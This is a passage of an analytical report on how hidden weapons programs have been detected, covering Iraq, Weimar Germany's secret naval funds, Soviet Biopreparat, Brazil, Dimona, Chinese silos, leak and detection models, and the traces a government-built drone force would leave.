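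Iraq's past deception and the shortage of new information explain the widespread suspicion of Iraq better than political pressure or a wish for war. Kay told the Senate in 2004 that French and German intelligence had also believed in the weapons, although both governments opposed the war. Albright, who worked outside government, warned in October 2002 of "deep concern that Iraq is making steady progress toward nuclear weapons". Politics better explains why American and British leaders presented a suspicion as a near certainty, and why they did not wait. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles in almost four months, but the invasion went ahead.

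### How a fairly good indicator produces mostly false alarms

Suppose 100 countries could build a certain weapon in secret and five are doing so. Analysts watch for an indicator, such as bulk orders for a dual-use part, that appears in 80 percent of countries with a program and 20 percent of those without one. They will therefore see it in four of the five countries with programs and in 19 of the 95 without.

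Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a country showing the indicator really has a program:

P(program | indicator) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17 percent

The indicator is four times as common in countries with a program as in those without, but about five out of six alarms are still false because far more countries have no program.

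Analysts can improve the result most by finding evidence that innocent countries rarely produce. If the indicator appeared in only 1 percent of innocent countries, the chance of a real program would rise from 17 to 81 percent. Iraq's growth medium was such evidence, since hospitals have no use for 100-kilogram drums of it. The aluminum tubes were weaker evidence, because an army that wanted rockets would have ordered much the same thing. Orders for small motors and cameras would be similarly weak evidence of an unchecked automated force.

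Iraq in 2002 was not an average country, however, so a starting probability of 5 percent was too low. An analyst who remembered 1991 might reasonably have started at 80 percent, and the original indicator would then have raised the figure to 94 percent.

The analyst's memory of 1991 would also affect how much a clean inspection counted. Suppose that inspectors would find a real program 70 percent of the time. After one search that finds nothing, the analyst should lower the estimate from 80 to about 55 percent, and after a second, independent one, to about 26 percent. But if the analyst believes Iraq hides things so well that inspectors would succeed only 10 percent of the time, the estimate will fall only to 78 percent after the first search and 76 percent after the second. Such an analyst could read years of clean inspection reports and hardly change his mind.

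A missed program therefore tends to make later analysts overestimate a country's weapons work, because they start out more suspicious and give less weight to searches that find nothing. Both adjustments are reasonable in moderation, but American analysts seem to have discounted the failed searches too heavily, since the inspectors of the late 1990s had access, records and experience that the IAEA had lacked at Tuwaitha in the 1980s.

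Duelfer writes that the 2003 error caused a crisis of confidence in American intelligence. Analysts who have been publicly wrong about one hidden program may demand much stronger evidence before they warn of the next, and a government that really is hiding one would then have more time to finish it.

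## Which signals gave other hidden programs away?

Inspectors recognized Iraq's biological weapons program largely from its orders for growth medium, and an engineer who fled Iraq helped them understand its calutrons. Six kinds of signal have exposed other hidden programs: money, purchases, sites and energy, people, tests and accidents, and unexplained silence.

Payments attract attention when they do not fit their stated purpose, and orders attract it when they do not fit the buyer. Both leave records that auditors and journalists can check without leaving the country. The buildings, roads and power lines that a program needs reveal production better than storage. According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, and instruments can detect their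 radiation only within about 100 meters. The academies consider a person who knows about such a store the surest way to find it. A government can screen its staff for potential informants but can never be certain of their loyalty.

Tests and accidents can alert outsiders to a hidden program, but foreign governments may still miss the preparations. According to RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), American officials first learned of India's May 1998 nuclear test from CNN, although they already knew that India wanted nuclear weapons and could probably build them.

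In 1942, Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Paternoster (1992), in *Nuclear Weapon Proliferation Indicators and Observables*, turned this signal into general advice for analysts at Los Alamos. He told them to watch for leading scientists who move to undisclosed places or suddenly publish less. But he also expected scientists in a weapons program to keep publishing some of their work, and he listed certain papers as warning signs. An analyst who treats both publishing and not publishing as suspicious can find something to worry about in almost any country, so silence is useful mainly as a reason to look for other evidence.

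### The film company that exposed a navy's secret funds

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having submarines or an air force. In early 1923 the navy put Captain Walter Lohmann in charge of the money it used to get around these limits. He had about $30 million in all, according to *The Lohmann Affair*, a declassified CIA history. Most of it came from the sale of scrapped warships. The Reichstag, the German parliament, had voted another $2.5 million during the French occupation of the Ruhr.

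Lohmann paid for a submarine design office in the Netherlands, arranged for a submarine to be built in Spain, and supported aircraft makers whose "commercial" prototypes closely resembled foreign warplanes. He chose the one inspector who audited his accounts, and that inspector could check the bookkeeping but had no authority to question what the money was for.

Lohmann then tried to replenish the funds through business. He backed one company to sell bacon to the British and another to make motor fuel from potatoes, and both failed. Between 1924 and 1927 he also put more than $2.5 million into Phoebus, a film company whose capital was only about $1 million. He wanted it to make patriotic films, and hoped to run spies from its foreign offices. He told his superiors about only one of his five grants to the company, and by 1927 he was signing loan guarantees on behalf of the German government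 without telling them.

Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the Berliner Tageblatt, was following the film industry's troubles when he began to suspect that Phoebus had official support. A former director who had resigned in disgust told him about the loans. Wenkel checked the story and published it on August 8 and 9, 1927, four and a half years after Lohmann took over the funds. But he thought the navy was paying for right-wing propaganda. His articles mentioned the bank through which Lohmann financed most of his projects, but no one followed that lead.

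To keep the purpose hidden, the cabinet put pressure on the newspaper, and the chancellor asked party leaders to stay quiet. The cabinet still needed the Reichstag's approval to pay off the Phoebus loans, so deputies had a good opportunity to ask why a naval officer was financing films. Only one of them, the Communist Ernst Schneller, accused the government of violating the treaty. He was right that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain, but he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping in order to attack the Soviet Union. Most newspapers ignored him, and the French news agency Havas reported his speech without comment.

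The American embassy in Berlin showed little curiosity about Lohmann's motives. The CIA's historian thought the British and French governments had probably understood the affair and chosen to overlook it, but had no British or French diplomatic reports to support this.

The scandal led to better supervision of the secret budget, but the budget continued. In late 1927 the cabinet set up a commission to approve all secret military projects. Its members were the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office. Germany's chief auditor therefore knew about the illegal weapons, but he also belonged to the body that approved them. The navy also gave its secret budget to an official who could not start projects of his own. Secret spending then rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933, with no further scandal of this kind.

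Two German officers, one from the army and one from the navy, described the change in much the same way. Scherff's outline for a naval history, *History of the German Navy 1919-1939*, says the navy hid its rearmament from both government and parliament until the Lohmann affair, and from 1928 armed with the government's tacit approval but still without parliament's knowledge. Schuessler's secret publication, *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (1937), records that the armed forces stopped using the inspecting body after Hitler took power in 1933. Only the audit office continued to check the spending, and the secret budget grew greatly.

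Some journalists kept reporting on illegal rearmament despite the risk of prosecution. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, finds that Germany's supreme court convicted journalists of treason in eleven cases. In 1931 it sentenced Carl von Ossietzky and Walter Kreiser to 18 months in prison for an article about a secret air force. Parliament gave them little help. Paul Levi, a Social Democratic lawyer, said in 1928 that nobody in his party's parliamentary group seriously opposed illegal rearmament. By then a better audit would probably have made little difference, since many deputies did not want to stop the program.

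### An anthrax outbreak and two defectors

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. It soon greatly expanded its own program and gave much of the work to a new organization called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. Officially Biopreparat developed civilian vaccines and medicines, and it did make some, so foreigners could know that its institutes existed without suspecting their purpose.

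An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, after a military laboratory there accidentally released spores into the air. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away the hospital records. American satellites had already photographed the laboratory, which American analysts suspected of weapons work. When Washington asked for an explanation in March 1980, Moscow again blamed contaminated meat.

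This explanation was believable because cattle in the region do catch anthrax and people can get it from eating them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on biological weapons, considered it plausible for years. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to Sverdlovsk to investigate. The team mapped the victims' homes and workplaces and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

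The outbreak was therefore strong evidence about one laboratory, but outsiders could not examine it properly until 13 years later, after the Soviet state had collapsed. The outbreak revealed little about Biopreparat, because the laboratory belonged to the Defense Ministry. Western governments learned Biopreparat's purpose in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France.

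The British and American governments privately raised Pasechnik's account with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied any weapons work. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, had helped prepare for those visits. He moved to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek, and described a program even larger than the one Pasechnik had known.

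Biopreparat had kept its purpose secret for about 15 years. Defectors can invent things, as Curveball later did about Iraq, and specialists doubt some of Alibek's more dramatic claims. But Alibek and Pasechnik had both held senior posts in Biopreparat, and their accounts broadly agreed. No Soviet legislator or auditor could have used any of these signals.

### A shaft in the Brazilian forest

Brazil's military government decided in 1978 to set up a secret nuclear program alongside its official one, and the secret program lasted until 1989, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The army, navy and air force all took part. Danilo Venturini, secretary general of the National Security Council, described the work in a top-secret paper and stressed the "firm intention" of using nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A spy who stole this paper would have learned that the program existed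 but found no order to build a bomb.

In 1986, a year after the civilian president José Sarney took office, Folha de S.Paulo's *Serra Do Cachimbo May Be Nuclear Test Site* reported that the military had dug what could be a nuclear test shaft at Serra do Cachimbo, a remote air force range in the Amazon region. It described the shaft as 320 meters deep and one meter wide. No more than 40 people had worked on it at a time, and only the directors of the state company that dug it could follow its progress. The company lacked the technology to dig such a wide hole, so the air force had imported drilling equipment from the United States. The article also included the project's internal name, which suggests that an insider had talked.

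Sarney said through his spokesman that no such document had ever reached his desk, and the head of his military staff called the report "absolutely untrue". In 2005 Sarney admitted that he had misled the public. As MercoPress (2005) reported, he said the discovery had surprised him and that he had feared for Brazil's improving relations with Argentina. He had ordered officials to seal the shaft and announce that it was for nuclear waste.

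Folha had already asked specialists about waste storage. A geologist who had studied the area for ten years said that water would seep through the rock, and a physicist doubted that Brazil would be worrying about waste so early. Their objections made the official explanation look weak but could not show that the military planned a nuclear test. Folha went further than its evidence when it reported that work on a warhead was already under way.

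A month later the CIA's *President Sarney and Brazil's Nuclear Policy* (1986) was more cautious. It described the work of all three armed services, including plans for a nuclear submarine, but found no "political decision" to build weapons. By April 1987 the Los Angeles Times (1987) was reporting on the navy's and air force's separate efforts to enrich uranium. Foreign analysts and newspaper readers now knew the outline of a program that Brazil's Congress had never openly approved.

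In 1987 the reporter Tania Malheiros revealed in Folha that Brazil's military was paying for the program through secret bank accounts code-named "Delta", and Congress then began its own investigation. By then the program had been running for about nine years. WISE International's *Does Brazil have the Bomb?*, a review of her later book, credits her with uncovering the accounts. Money was probably a better lead for legislators than the shaft, because they could demand bank records but would have needed the air force's help to inspect the range.

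In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, visited Cachimbo and publicly closed the shaft. The civilian authorities may not have known everything about the program. Santana, a former official who took office in April 1990, later told reporters that the Atomic Energy Commission did not obtain a container of foreign enriched uranium until that August. He would not name the country that supplied it, and the MercoPress (2005) report depends on his word. Outsiders generally accept that Brazil was pursuing a bomb, but Brazilian politicians and scientists were still debating this almost three decades after Folha's report, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014).

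### Guided tours of Dimona

In the mid-1950s Israel secretly committed to a nuclear program that would give it the option of building weapons. In 1957 France agreed to help it build a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and an underground plant for extracting plutonium. Shimon Peres, the defense official in charge, raised part of the money from private donors, so that money was not in the budget that the Knesset, Israel's parliament, voted on.

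American U-2 spy planes photographed the excavation for Israel's reactor in 1958, but Washington did not recognize the site as a nuclear complex until late 1960. When Americans asked about it, Israeli officials called it a textile factory and later a metallurgical research center. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion first told the Knesset about the reactor publicly in December 1960, after the United States had identified it and as the story was appearing in foreign newspapers. He misleadingly said it was a research reactor for peaceful purposes.

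In a passage quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr argue that American pressure on the suppliers, France and Norway, might have ended Israel's reactor project if Washington had understood the site a year or two sooner. At that stage, Israel could not have finished the reactor alone.

From 1961 to 1969, American scientists visited Dimona about once a year. The visits usually lasted a single day, on dates Israel had agreed to in advance, and Israeli staff decided where the scientists went. The scientists saw a working reactor and reported no sign of a weapons program, because their hosts kept them away from the underground plutonium plant. The visits were no use as evidence of Israel's intentions, and they did harm because each report gave Washington a reason to delay confronting a friendly government.

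Other intelligence services reached very different conclusions:

- Britain judged in 1961 that the program's purpose was partly military. By 1973 it thought Israel might be able to produce a few weapons very quickly.
- West Germany estimated in 1974 that Israel had had enough plutonium for four or five bombs since 1970. It raised the figure to 15 bombs in 1981, but in 1985 still had no proof that Israel possessed any.
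- East Germany's secret police confirmed in 1970 that Israel could build weapons, but depended on Western sources for the suggestion that it had done so. The country's military intelligence service announced in 1988 that Israel had exactly 20 warheads, which did not persuade the secret police.

According to the Wilson Center's article, the CIA's foreign counterparts did even worse than the CIA. That seems unfair to the British, who understood the reactor's purpose within about a year of its exposure. The services had more trouble judging the program's progress than its purpose, because they could not see how much plutonium Israel was extracting.

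In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had worked in the underground plant of Israel's nuclear weapons program, gave a London newspaper photographs and a detailed description of the plant. The program was then about three decades old. Israel imprisoned Vanunu and still does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

### Missile silos that anyone could count

China hides how many nuclear weapons it is building, though it has never hidden that it has them. In June 2021 American researchers announced that they had found a large field of missile silos under construction in western China. The next month researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found a second field, with more than 100 suspected silos. Both groups used commercial satellite images and had no access to secret intelligence. They recognized the silos because the builders had put similar domed covers over them and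 spaced them in a regular grid. Work had probably begun only about a year earlier on one field and a few months earlier on the other.

Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, explained why outsiders could now do this. Planet, which supplied the pictures, operated more than 200 satellites and claimed to photograph all the Earth's land every day. In earlier decades, a few governments controlled nearly all such pictures and decided whether to release them.

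After the second discovery, U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, all but confirmed the finding on Twitter. The American military had probably known about the silos for some time. Good Authority suggests the military kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher policy toward China. If the military already knew, the public discovery mattered less to American intelligence than to members of Congress and voters, who no longer had to wait for an official to tell them.

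China may also have wanted outsiders to see the silos. The nuclear policy specialist James Acton described a possible "shell game", in which China would build more silos than it had missiles and move the missiles among them. The researchers had found the construction early and could count the silos, but they could not see what was inside, so the number of new weapons remained uncertain.

### Signals at home and abroad

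The table shows who received each kind of signal while the program, or its hidden part, was still secret. "Home" means legislators, auditors or reporters in the program's own country, "abroad" means only foreigners, and "both" means that separate signals of that kind reached each group.

| Program | Money | Purchases | Sites and energy | People | Tests and accidents | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
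| Germany, naval rearmament | Home | — | Home | Home | — | — |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | — | — | Abroad | Abroad | Abroad | — |
| Brazil, parallel program | Home | Home | Home | Home | — | — |
| Israel, Dimona | — | — | Abroad | Abroad | — | — |
| China, missile silos | — | — | Abroad | — | — | — |
| United States, Manhattan Project | Home | — | Home | Both | — | Abroad |
| South Africa, nuclear bombs | — | — | Abroad | Both | Abroad (false lead) | — |
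| Iraq, nuclear and biological weapons | — | Abroad | Abroad | Abroad | — | — |

Evidence of spending reached overseers at home in three of the eight programs, but it was never what first exposed a program to foreigners. All three countries had legislators who could ask about spending. But the Reichstag and Brazil's Congress began asking only after newspapers had published the story, and the spending alone did not reveal the purpose of any of the three programs.

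Every program's sites gave some sign of it, but in five cases only foreigners noticed, mostly from the air or from space. Foreigners also learned more from people, because a defector or a spy could tell a foreign service things he would have been imprisoned for revealing at home. Only foreigners noticed the tests, the accidents and the one case of silence. All eight programs in the table eventually became known, so it cannot show how often such signals go unnoticed. Researchers have tried to estimate that from larger sets of cases.

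## How often, and how early, are secret programs found?

Researchers disagree about how accurate old intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programs were. By one count, American and British agencies were right well over 90 percent of the time during the Cold War, but by another, American agencies were right only about a third of the time.

The higher figure comes from Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, who spent several years in government archives comparing American, British, West German and East German estimates. He reported in Good Authority that the Americans did best and the British came second, while the continental services were wrong about half the time. Agencies that erred usually thought a program was less advanced than it was. Since the 1960s, such underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, so he regards the 2003 overestimate of Iraq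 as a major exception. The Belfer Center's summary of his study, *The Half-Lives of Others*, adds that the errors were systematic.

The lower figure follows from *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. He used declassified American estimates that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had sorted into correct, too low and too high. Miller kept the 60 estimates about countries that were actually pursuing nuclear weapons, 15 countries in all. His percentages work out to 21 estimates that were too low, 18 that were too high and 21 that were correct.

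Miller and Bollfrass probably counted different things. Miller left out countries that were not seeking the bomb, which are usually easy to assess correctly. Suppose an agency assesses 100 countries, five of which have secret programs, and reports that none of the 100 does. It is right about 95 percent of them but has missed every program. If many of Bollfrass's correct estimates concerned countries with nothing to hide, his figure is poor evidence of how often agencies detect secret programs. Overseers need to know that rate, and Miller's sample comes closer to measuring it.

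### Reactors attract attention and false alarms

Miller argues that a civilian nuclear energy program makes a parallel weapons program easier to detect, even if it also helps the government build a bomb. Many analysts had assumed that it does help, partly because power reactors provide a peaceful reason to train physicists and buy sensitive equipment. But the government has to keep buying from foreign firms, which gives spies a chance to learn what it is doing. Its reactors and research centers are also obvious places to watch, and they are generally subject to international inspections.

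He had no direct measure of when each program was detected, so he looked at how often American agencies underestimated these programs. The counts below follow from the percentages he reports.

| Country's energy program | Estimates | Too low | Too high | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running or under construction | 27 | 4 (15%) | 13 (48%) | 10 (37%) |
| No power reactor | 33 | 17 (52%) | 5 (15%) | 11 (33%) |

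American analysts were much less likely to underestimate a weapons program in a country with reactors than in one without. But they made nearly as many mistakes about countries with reactors, mostly by overestimating their programs. Closer attention seems to have led analysts to miss fewer programs but exaggerate more of them.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The 60 estimates cover only 15 countries and are not independent, since analysts who misjudge a country one year may well repeat the mistake the next. The difference in underestimates is also no longer statistically significant if Miller counts only reactors already in operation. South Africa does not fit the pattern, because it had an energy program and American agencies still mostly underestimated its weapons work.

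Bollfrass's results only partly agree with Miller's. Bollfrass found that stricter inspections went with better estimates, as Miller's argument would predict. But he also found that agencies more often misjudged countries that produced nuclear energy, whereas Miller found almost no difference in accuracy between those countries and others. Agencies also did worse on programs that imported a lot, although foreign orders ought to make a program easier to follow. British and American intelligence, for example, watched Abdul Qadeer Khan buy equipment for Pakistan but still underestimated the country's progress, according to Bollfrass. A shipment can show that a country wants centrifuges without showing whether its engineers can make them work.

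Miller, however, classes most American estimates of Pakistan as correct or too high. Scholars can reach opposite verdicts on the same country because an agency may be right about what a government wants but wrong about how soon it will succeed. Bollfrass points out that even a country's leaders may not know whether they will build a weapon, or how fast. He found that analysts got useful hints from diplomacy by looking at which restrictions a government refused and asking what options it was trying to keep open.

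A large, openly acknowledged drone industry might affect foreign intelligence the way Miller thinks reactors do. More analysts would watch the country, and more of them would raise false alarms.

### How long it takes to notice, understand and act

North Korea began building a reactor in about 1980, and American intelligence noticed it in 1982. According to Miller, Washington did not realize until 1984 that the reactor was larger than it had thought and well suited to making plutonium, and was not convinced until 1989 that North Korea wanted nuclear weapons. The United States organized international action in 1992. By then, the IAEA concluded, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

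American analysts therefore learned of the reactor after two years and were sure of its purpose after nine. Organizing a response took three more years. A study that recorded only whether analysts had found the reactor would count this as a success.

Wrong assumptions can delay detection even longer. In 1983, two years after Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". It judged that Iraq could have a weapon by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon sold it a large reactor. The analysts were watching for a reactor purchase, which enrichment doesn't require.

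In the cases described earlier, outsiders took about three years to recognize the Dimona reactor, eight to learn of Brazil's test shaft, ten to understand Iraq's enrichment program and about fifteen to learn what Biopreparat was for. These delays are long compared with the time a government might need to assemble a force of drones.

Earlier detection does not seem to have stopped many programs either. Miller counts 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1954. Four of the nine with energy programs acquired them, as did three of the eight without. Yet the United States sanctioned the countries with energy programs in 29 percent of the years they pursued weapons, compared with 9 percent for the others. Seventeen cases are too few to show that the extra pressure made no difference, and Miller argues that sanctions can at least buy time. But these cases give little reason to think that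 a program is almost certain to fail once outsiders know about it.

### The programs missing from every count

Every study of this kind starts from a list of known programs, so researchers cannot count undiscovered programs as failures of detection.

Suppose governments have started 20 secret programs, and outsiders have found 15 of them after an average of six years. Outsiders have missed a quarter of the programs, but a researcher who studies only the 15 will conclude that they find every program, in about six years on average. If the other five come to light after 30 years, the average delay for all 20 will double to 12 years.

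The problem may be especially bad for gas centrifuges. Miller cites research by R. Scott Kemp, who found that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. A small centrifuge plant gives off almost no signals that instruments can detect from a distance. We know about these cases only because they came to light later, and we cannot tell from them how many others there have been.

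The surviving records may also mislead because governments decide which estimates to declassify, and Miller warns that they may have released too few of the ones that underestimated a program. Scholars also disagree about what counts as a program. The list Miller uses treats Australia and Egypt as pursuing nuclear weapons in 1966, but American intelligence concluded that year that neither was. Either the analysts missed two programs or the list is too broad. None of his 60 estimates covers either country.

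Few finished nuclear arsenals have probably escaped notice, because a government that wants a bomb to deter its enemies has to let them suspect that it has one, as South Africa did. Programs that a government dropped early are much more likely to have gone unnoticed. By contrast with a nuclear deterrent, an unchecked automated force meant for use at home would give the ruler little reason to reveal it before he used it.

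### A formula for leaks

Another approach is to ignore the list of known programs and ask how long a group of people can keep a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, did this to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would need too many participants to last. His model has two steps:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫φ dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

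Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that a given person exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Each person keeps the secret for the year with probability 1 − p, so all N keep it with probability (1 − p)^N, and φ is the chance that at least one person exposes it. Grimes treats φ as the yearly rate of leaks and adds it up over time to get L(t), the probability that the secret is out by year t.

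In the first version, he multiplied the current value of φ by the number of years elapsed. This works if N stays the same. But if participants die, φ falls, and the calculated probability that the secret has already leaked can fall too, even though a leak can't be undone. For 5,000 participants with an average age of 40, it peaked at 38 percent after 29 years and then declined. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication with the integral above, so that the probability can only rise.

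To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it did, and calculated from this a minimum value of p.

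| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

If 20,000 people know about a weapons program, then with the lowest p, the chance that all of them stay silent for a year is (1 − 0.00000409)^20,000, or about 0.921, so φ is about 0.079. Over three years, L is 1 − exp(−3 × 0.079), or about 21 percent. If only 200 people know, φ is about 0.0008 and L over three years is about 0.25 percent.

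| Chance of exposure within three years | 20,000 people know | 200 people know |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest p (PRISM) | 21% | 0.25% |
| Highest p (FBI forensics) | 95% | 13% |

With the lowest p, reducing the group from 20,000 to 200 makes exposure about 85 times less likely, which is why it matters how many people an automated force would need. With the highest p, the same reduction makes exposure only about seven times less likely, partly because of a flaw in the formula. Since φ cannot exceed 1, L cannot exceed 95 percent in three years, even if a million people know.

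### Why the formula is a weak guide to weapons programs

The highest p in the table is 60 times the lowest, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth for a weapons program. All three secrets came out, so a sample that also included well-kept secrets would give a lower p. Grimes admits this possibility but thinks he has more than made up for it by overstating the number of people involved.

Grimes certainly overstated the number of people who knew about PRISM, because he counted the entire NSA staff. If only 300 of the 30,000 knew about the program, p would be about 100 times higher. A secret shared by 200 people would then have a 21 percent chance of coming out within three years, the same as the secret shared by 20,000 in the example above. Combining his lowest p with a strict count of those who know therefore makes a secret look much safer than it is.

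The formula also assumes that each person's chance of talking in a given year is independent of everyone else's. But people in the same program have usually passed the same screening and fear the same punishment. A single arrest may silence hundreds of them, or a resignation may encourage several others to talk.

Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but his own FBI case suggests otherwise. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked at the FBI, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about the faulty science between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. A leak may also reach the wrong audience. If 1,000 people understood the purpose of the Manhattan Project, the formula gives a 1 to 48 percent chance of exposure within three years, depending on p. At least two scientists did pass the secret to Moscow, but Congress learned nothing from them.

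For weapons programs, the formula's most serious omission is discovery by outsiders. It covers only people, one of the six kinds of signal described earlier. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, acknowledges this omission and notes that such discovery would make exposure more likely. Even if none of a factory's 200 informed employees talked, outsiders might notice its electricity use, its deliveries or the building itself.

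In the same paper he rejects the objection that compartmentalization could keep most participants ignorant. He argues that scientists check one another's published results, so a few of them could not fool the rest. That argument works for a medical hoax but not for a weapons program, where officials can forbid anyone to check.

### A race between hiding and finding

All of this evidence comes from the past, and new technology could make secret programs easier or harder to find. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, simulated a contest between technologies that help a government build a bomb discreetly and technologies that help outsiders notice. The first group includes 3D printing and AI systems that can stand in for scarce experts, and the second includes better satellites and software that searches trade records.

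Allison and Herzog give each side a score. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, because most experts think detection is now ahead. Concealment then grows along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g takes three values. The slowest gives a doubling time of about three years, which matches the recent spread of 3D printing. The middle one gives about two years, and the fastest gives seven months, a 2025 figure for how quickly some AI capabilities were doubling. Detection improves in jumps because governments tend to upgrade it only after a crisis. The detection score D rises by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In a more ambitious version, governments make three large upgrades by year six, which bring D to 82.

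The gap between the scores determines the chance that outsiders detect an attempt to build a bomb:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D)))

The chance of detection rises steeply as detection gains on concealment. It is 12 percent when concealment leads by 10 points and 98 percent when detection leads by 10, and it never falls below 10 percent. The ambitious upgrades make the change steeper by raising the 0.4 to 0.6.

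Allison and Herzog set the rate of attempts in the model at 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Once concealment is well ahead of detection, about 90 percent of attempts stay hidden, so each further year adds about 0.045 expected undetected attempts. In the slowest scenario, concealment overtakes detection after 6.3 years. The remaining 3.7 years of the decade add about 0.17 expected undetected attempts, which means a 16 percent chance of at least one.

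In another version, governments notice that hiding has become easier, and up to four times as many try. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

| Growth of concealment | Ordinary upgrades | Large upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
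| Fast | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Large upgrades nearly eliminate the risk if concealment improves slowly, but if it improves quickly, they hardly help unless more governments are tempted to try. Allison and Herzog conclude that when concealment improves quickly, governments would do better to restrict the enabling technologies or give other countries less reason to want a bomb. They also find that, in this case, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does.

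The advice to act early seems sound, since an upgrade makes little difference once concealment is far ahead. But the bleak result for fast growth depends heavily on the assumed ceilings. Concealment can reach 120, while even the ambitious upgrades take detection only to 82, so concealment must eventually win. If concealment's ceiling were 80, detection would regain the lead in year six. Nobody has measured either ceiling, and the scores have no units. AI systems that double their skill at some tasks every seven months do not also double a government's ability to hide a uranium plant.

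The selection problem also affects the estimated rate of attempts. Allison and Herzog check their assumed rate of 0.05 attempts a year against four secret nuclear efforts that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding the two that began before 1991 gives a rate close to theirs, about 0.06 a year. But this check includes only programs that were found. If an equal number stayed hidden, the true rate would be about twice as high.

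At least one of their claims about the model is also hard to reconcile with its equations. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fast scenarios. Under their formula, that change would lower the share of attempts that stay hidden only from 90 to 85 percent, which reduces the expected number of undetected attempts by about 6 percent.

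Allison and Herzog say their index is "not intended as a predictive tool". A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which of them matter most, but not whether they are true. It also doesn't help answer how early outsiders would find a program, because it gives each attempt a single chance of detection, set by the scores when the attempt begins. In reality, outsiders get new chances every year that a program continues.

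The starting scores would also be hard to justify for an unchecked automated force. Allison and Herzog explain that a government can assemble a nuclear weapon in a small laboratory, where outsiders would struggle to see it. Monitors therefore focus on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, which is usually much easier to see. An armed drone needs neither material, so detection might not start with an advantage.

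## What traces would building an unchecked automated force leave?

A government that wants a nuclear bomb must build a distinctive plant before it has any weapon. Someone building a force of armed drones and ground robots can start with one machine and add more, and nearly everything they buy has a civilian use.

Anyone building such a force would still need factories, parts, explosives or guns, places to test and store the machines, some computing, and people. Each leaves traces, and outsiders have followed one very large drone factory almost from its beginning.

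### Parts, factories and explosives

A small attack drone consists of a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a flight computer and an explosive charge. Ukraine makes more than a million small drones a year, many of them in scattered workshops. Russia uses satellites and informants to look for these workshops so it can bomb them, but it has not stopped production. If Russia cannot find most of them, a legislative committee probably couldn't either, although the committee could demand documents and Russia cannot.

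Large orders for parts are easier to notice than small ones. A hobby supplier might sell 4,000 motors, enough for a thousand drones, without questioning the order. An order for 400,000, enough for a hundred thousand drones, should stand out in trade records if the buyer has no known customers. Even then, an analyst may not be able to tell what the motors are for, as with Iraq's aluminum tubes, because farms, film crews and delivery companies buy similar ones. Ground robots that carry machine guns are easier to identify from their parts, since few civilian machines need a stabilized gun mount.

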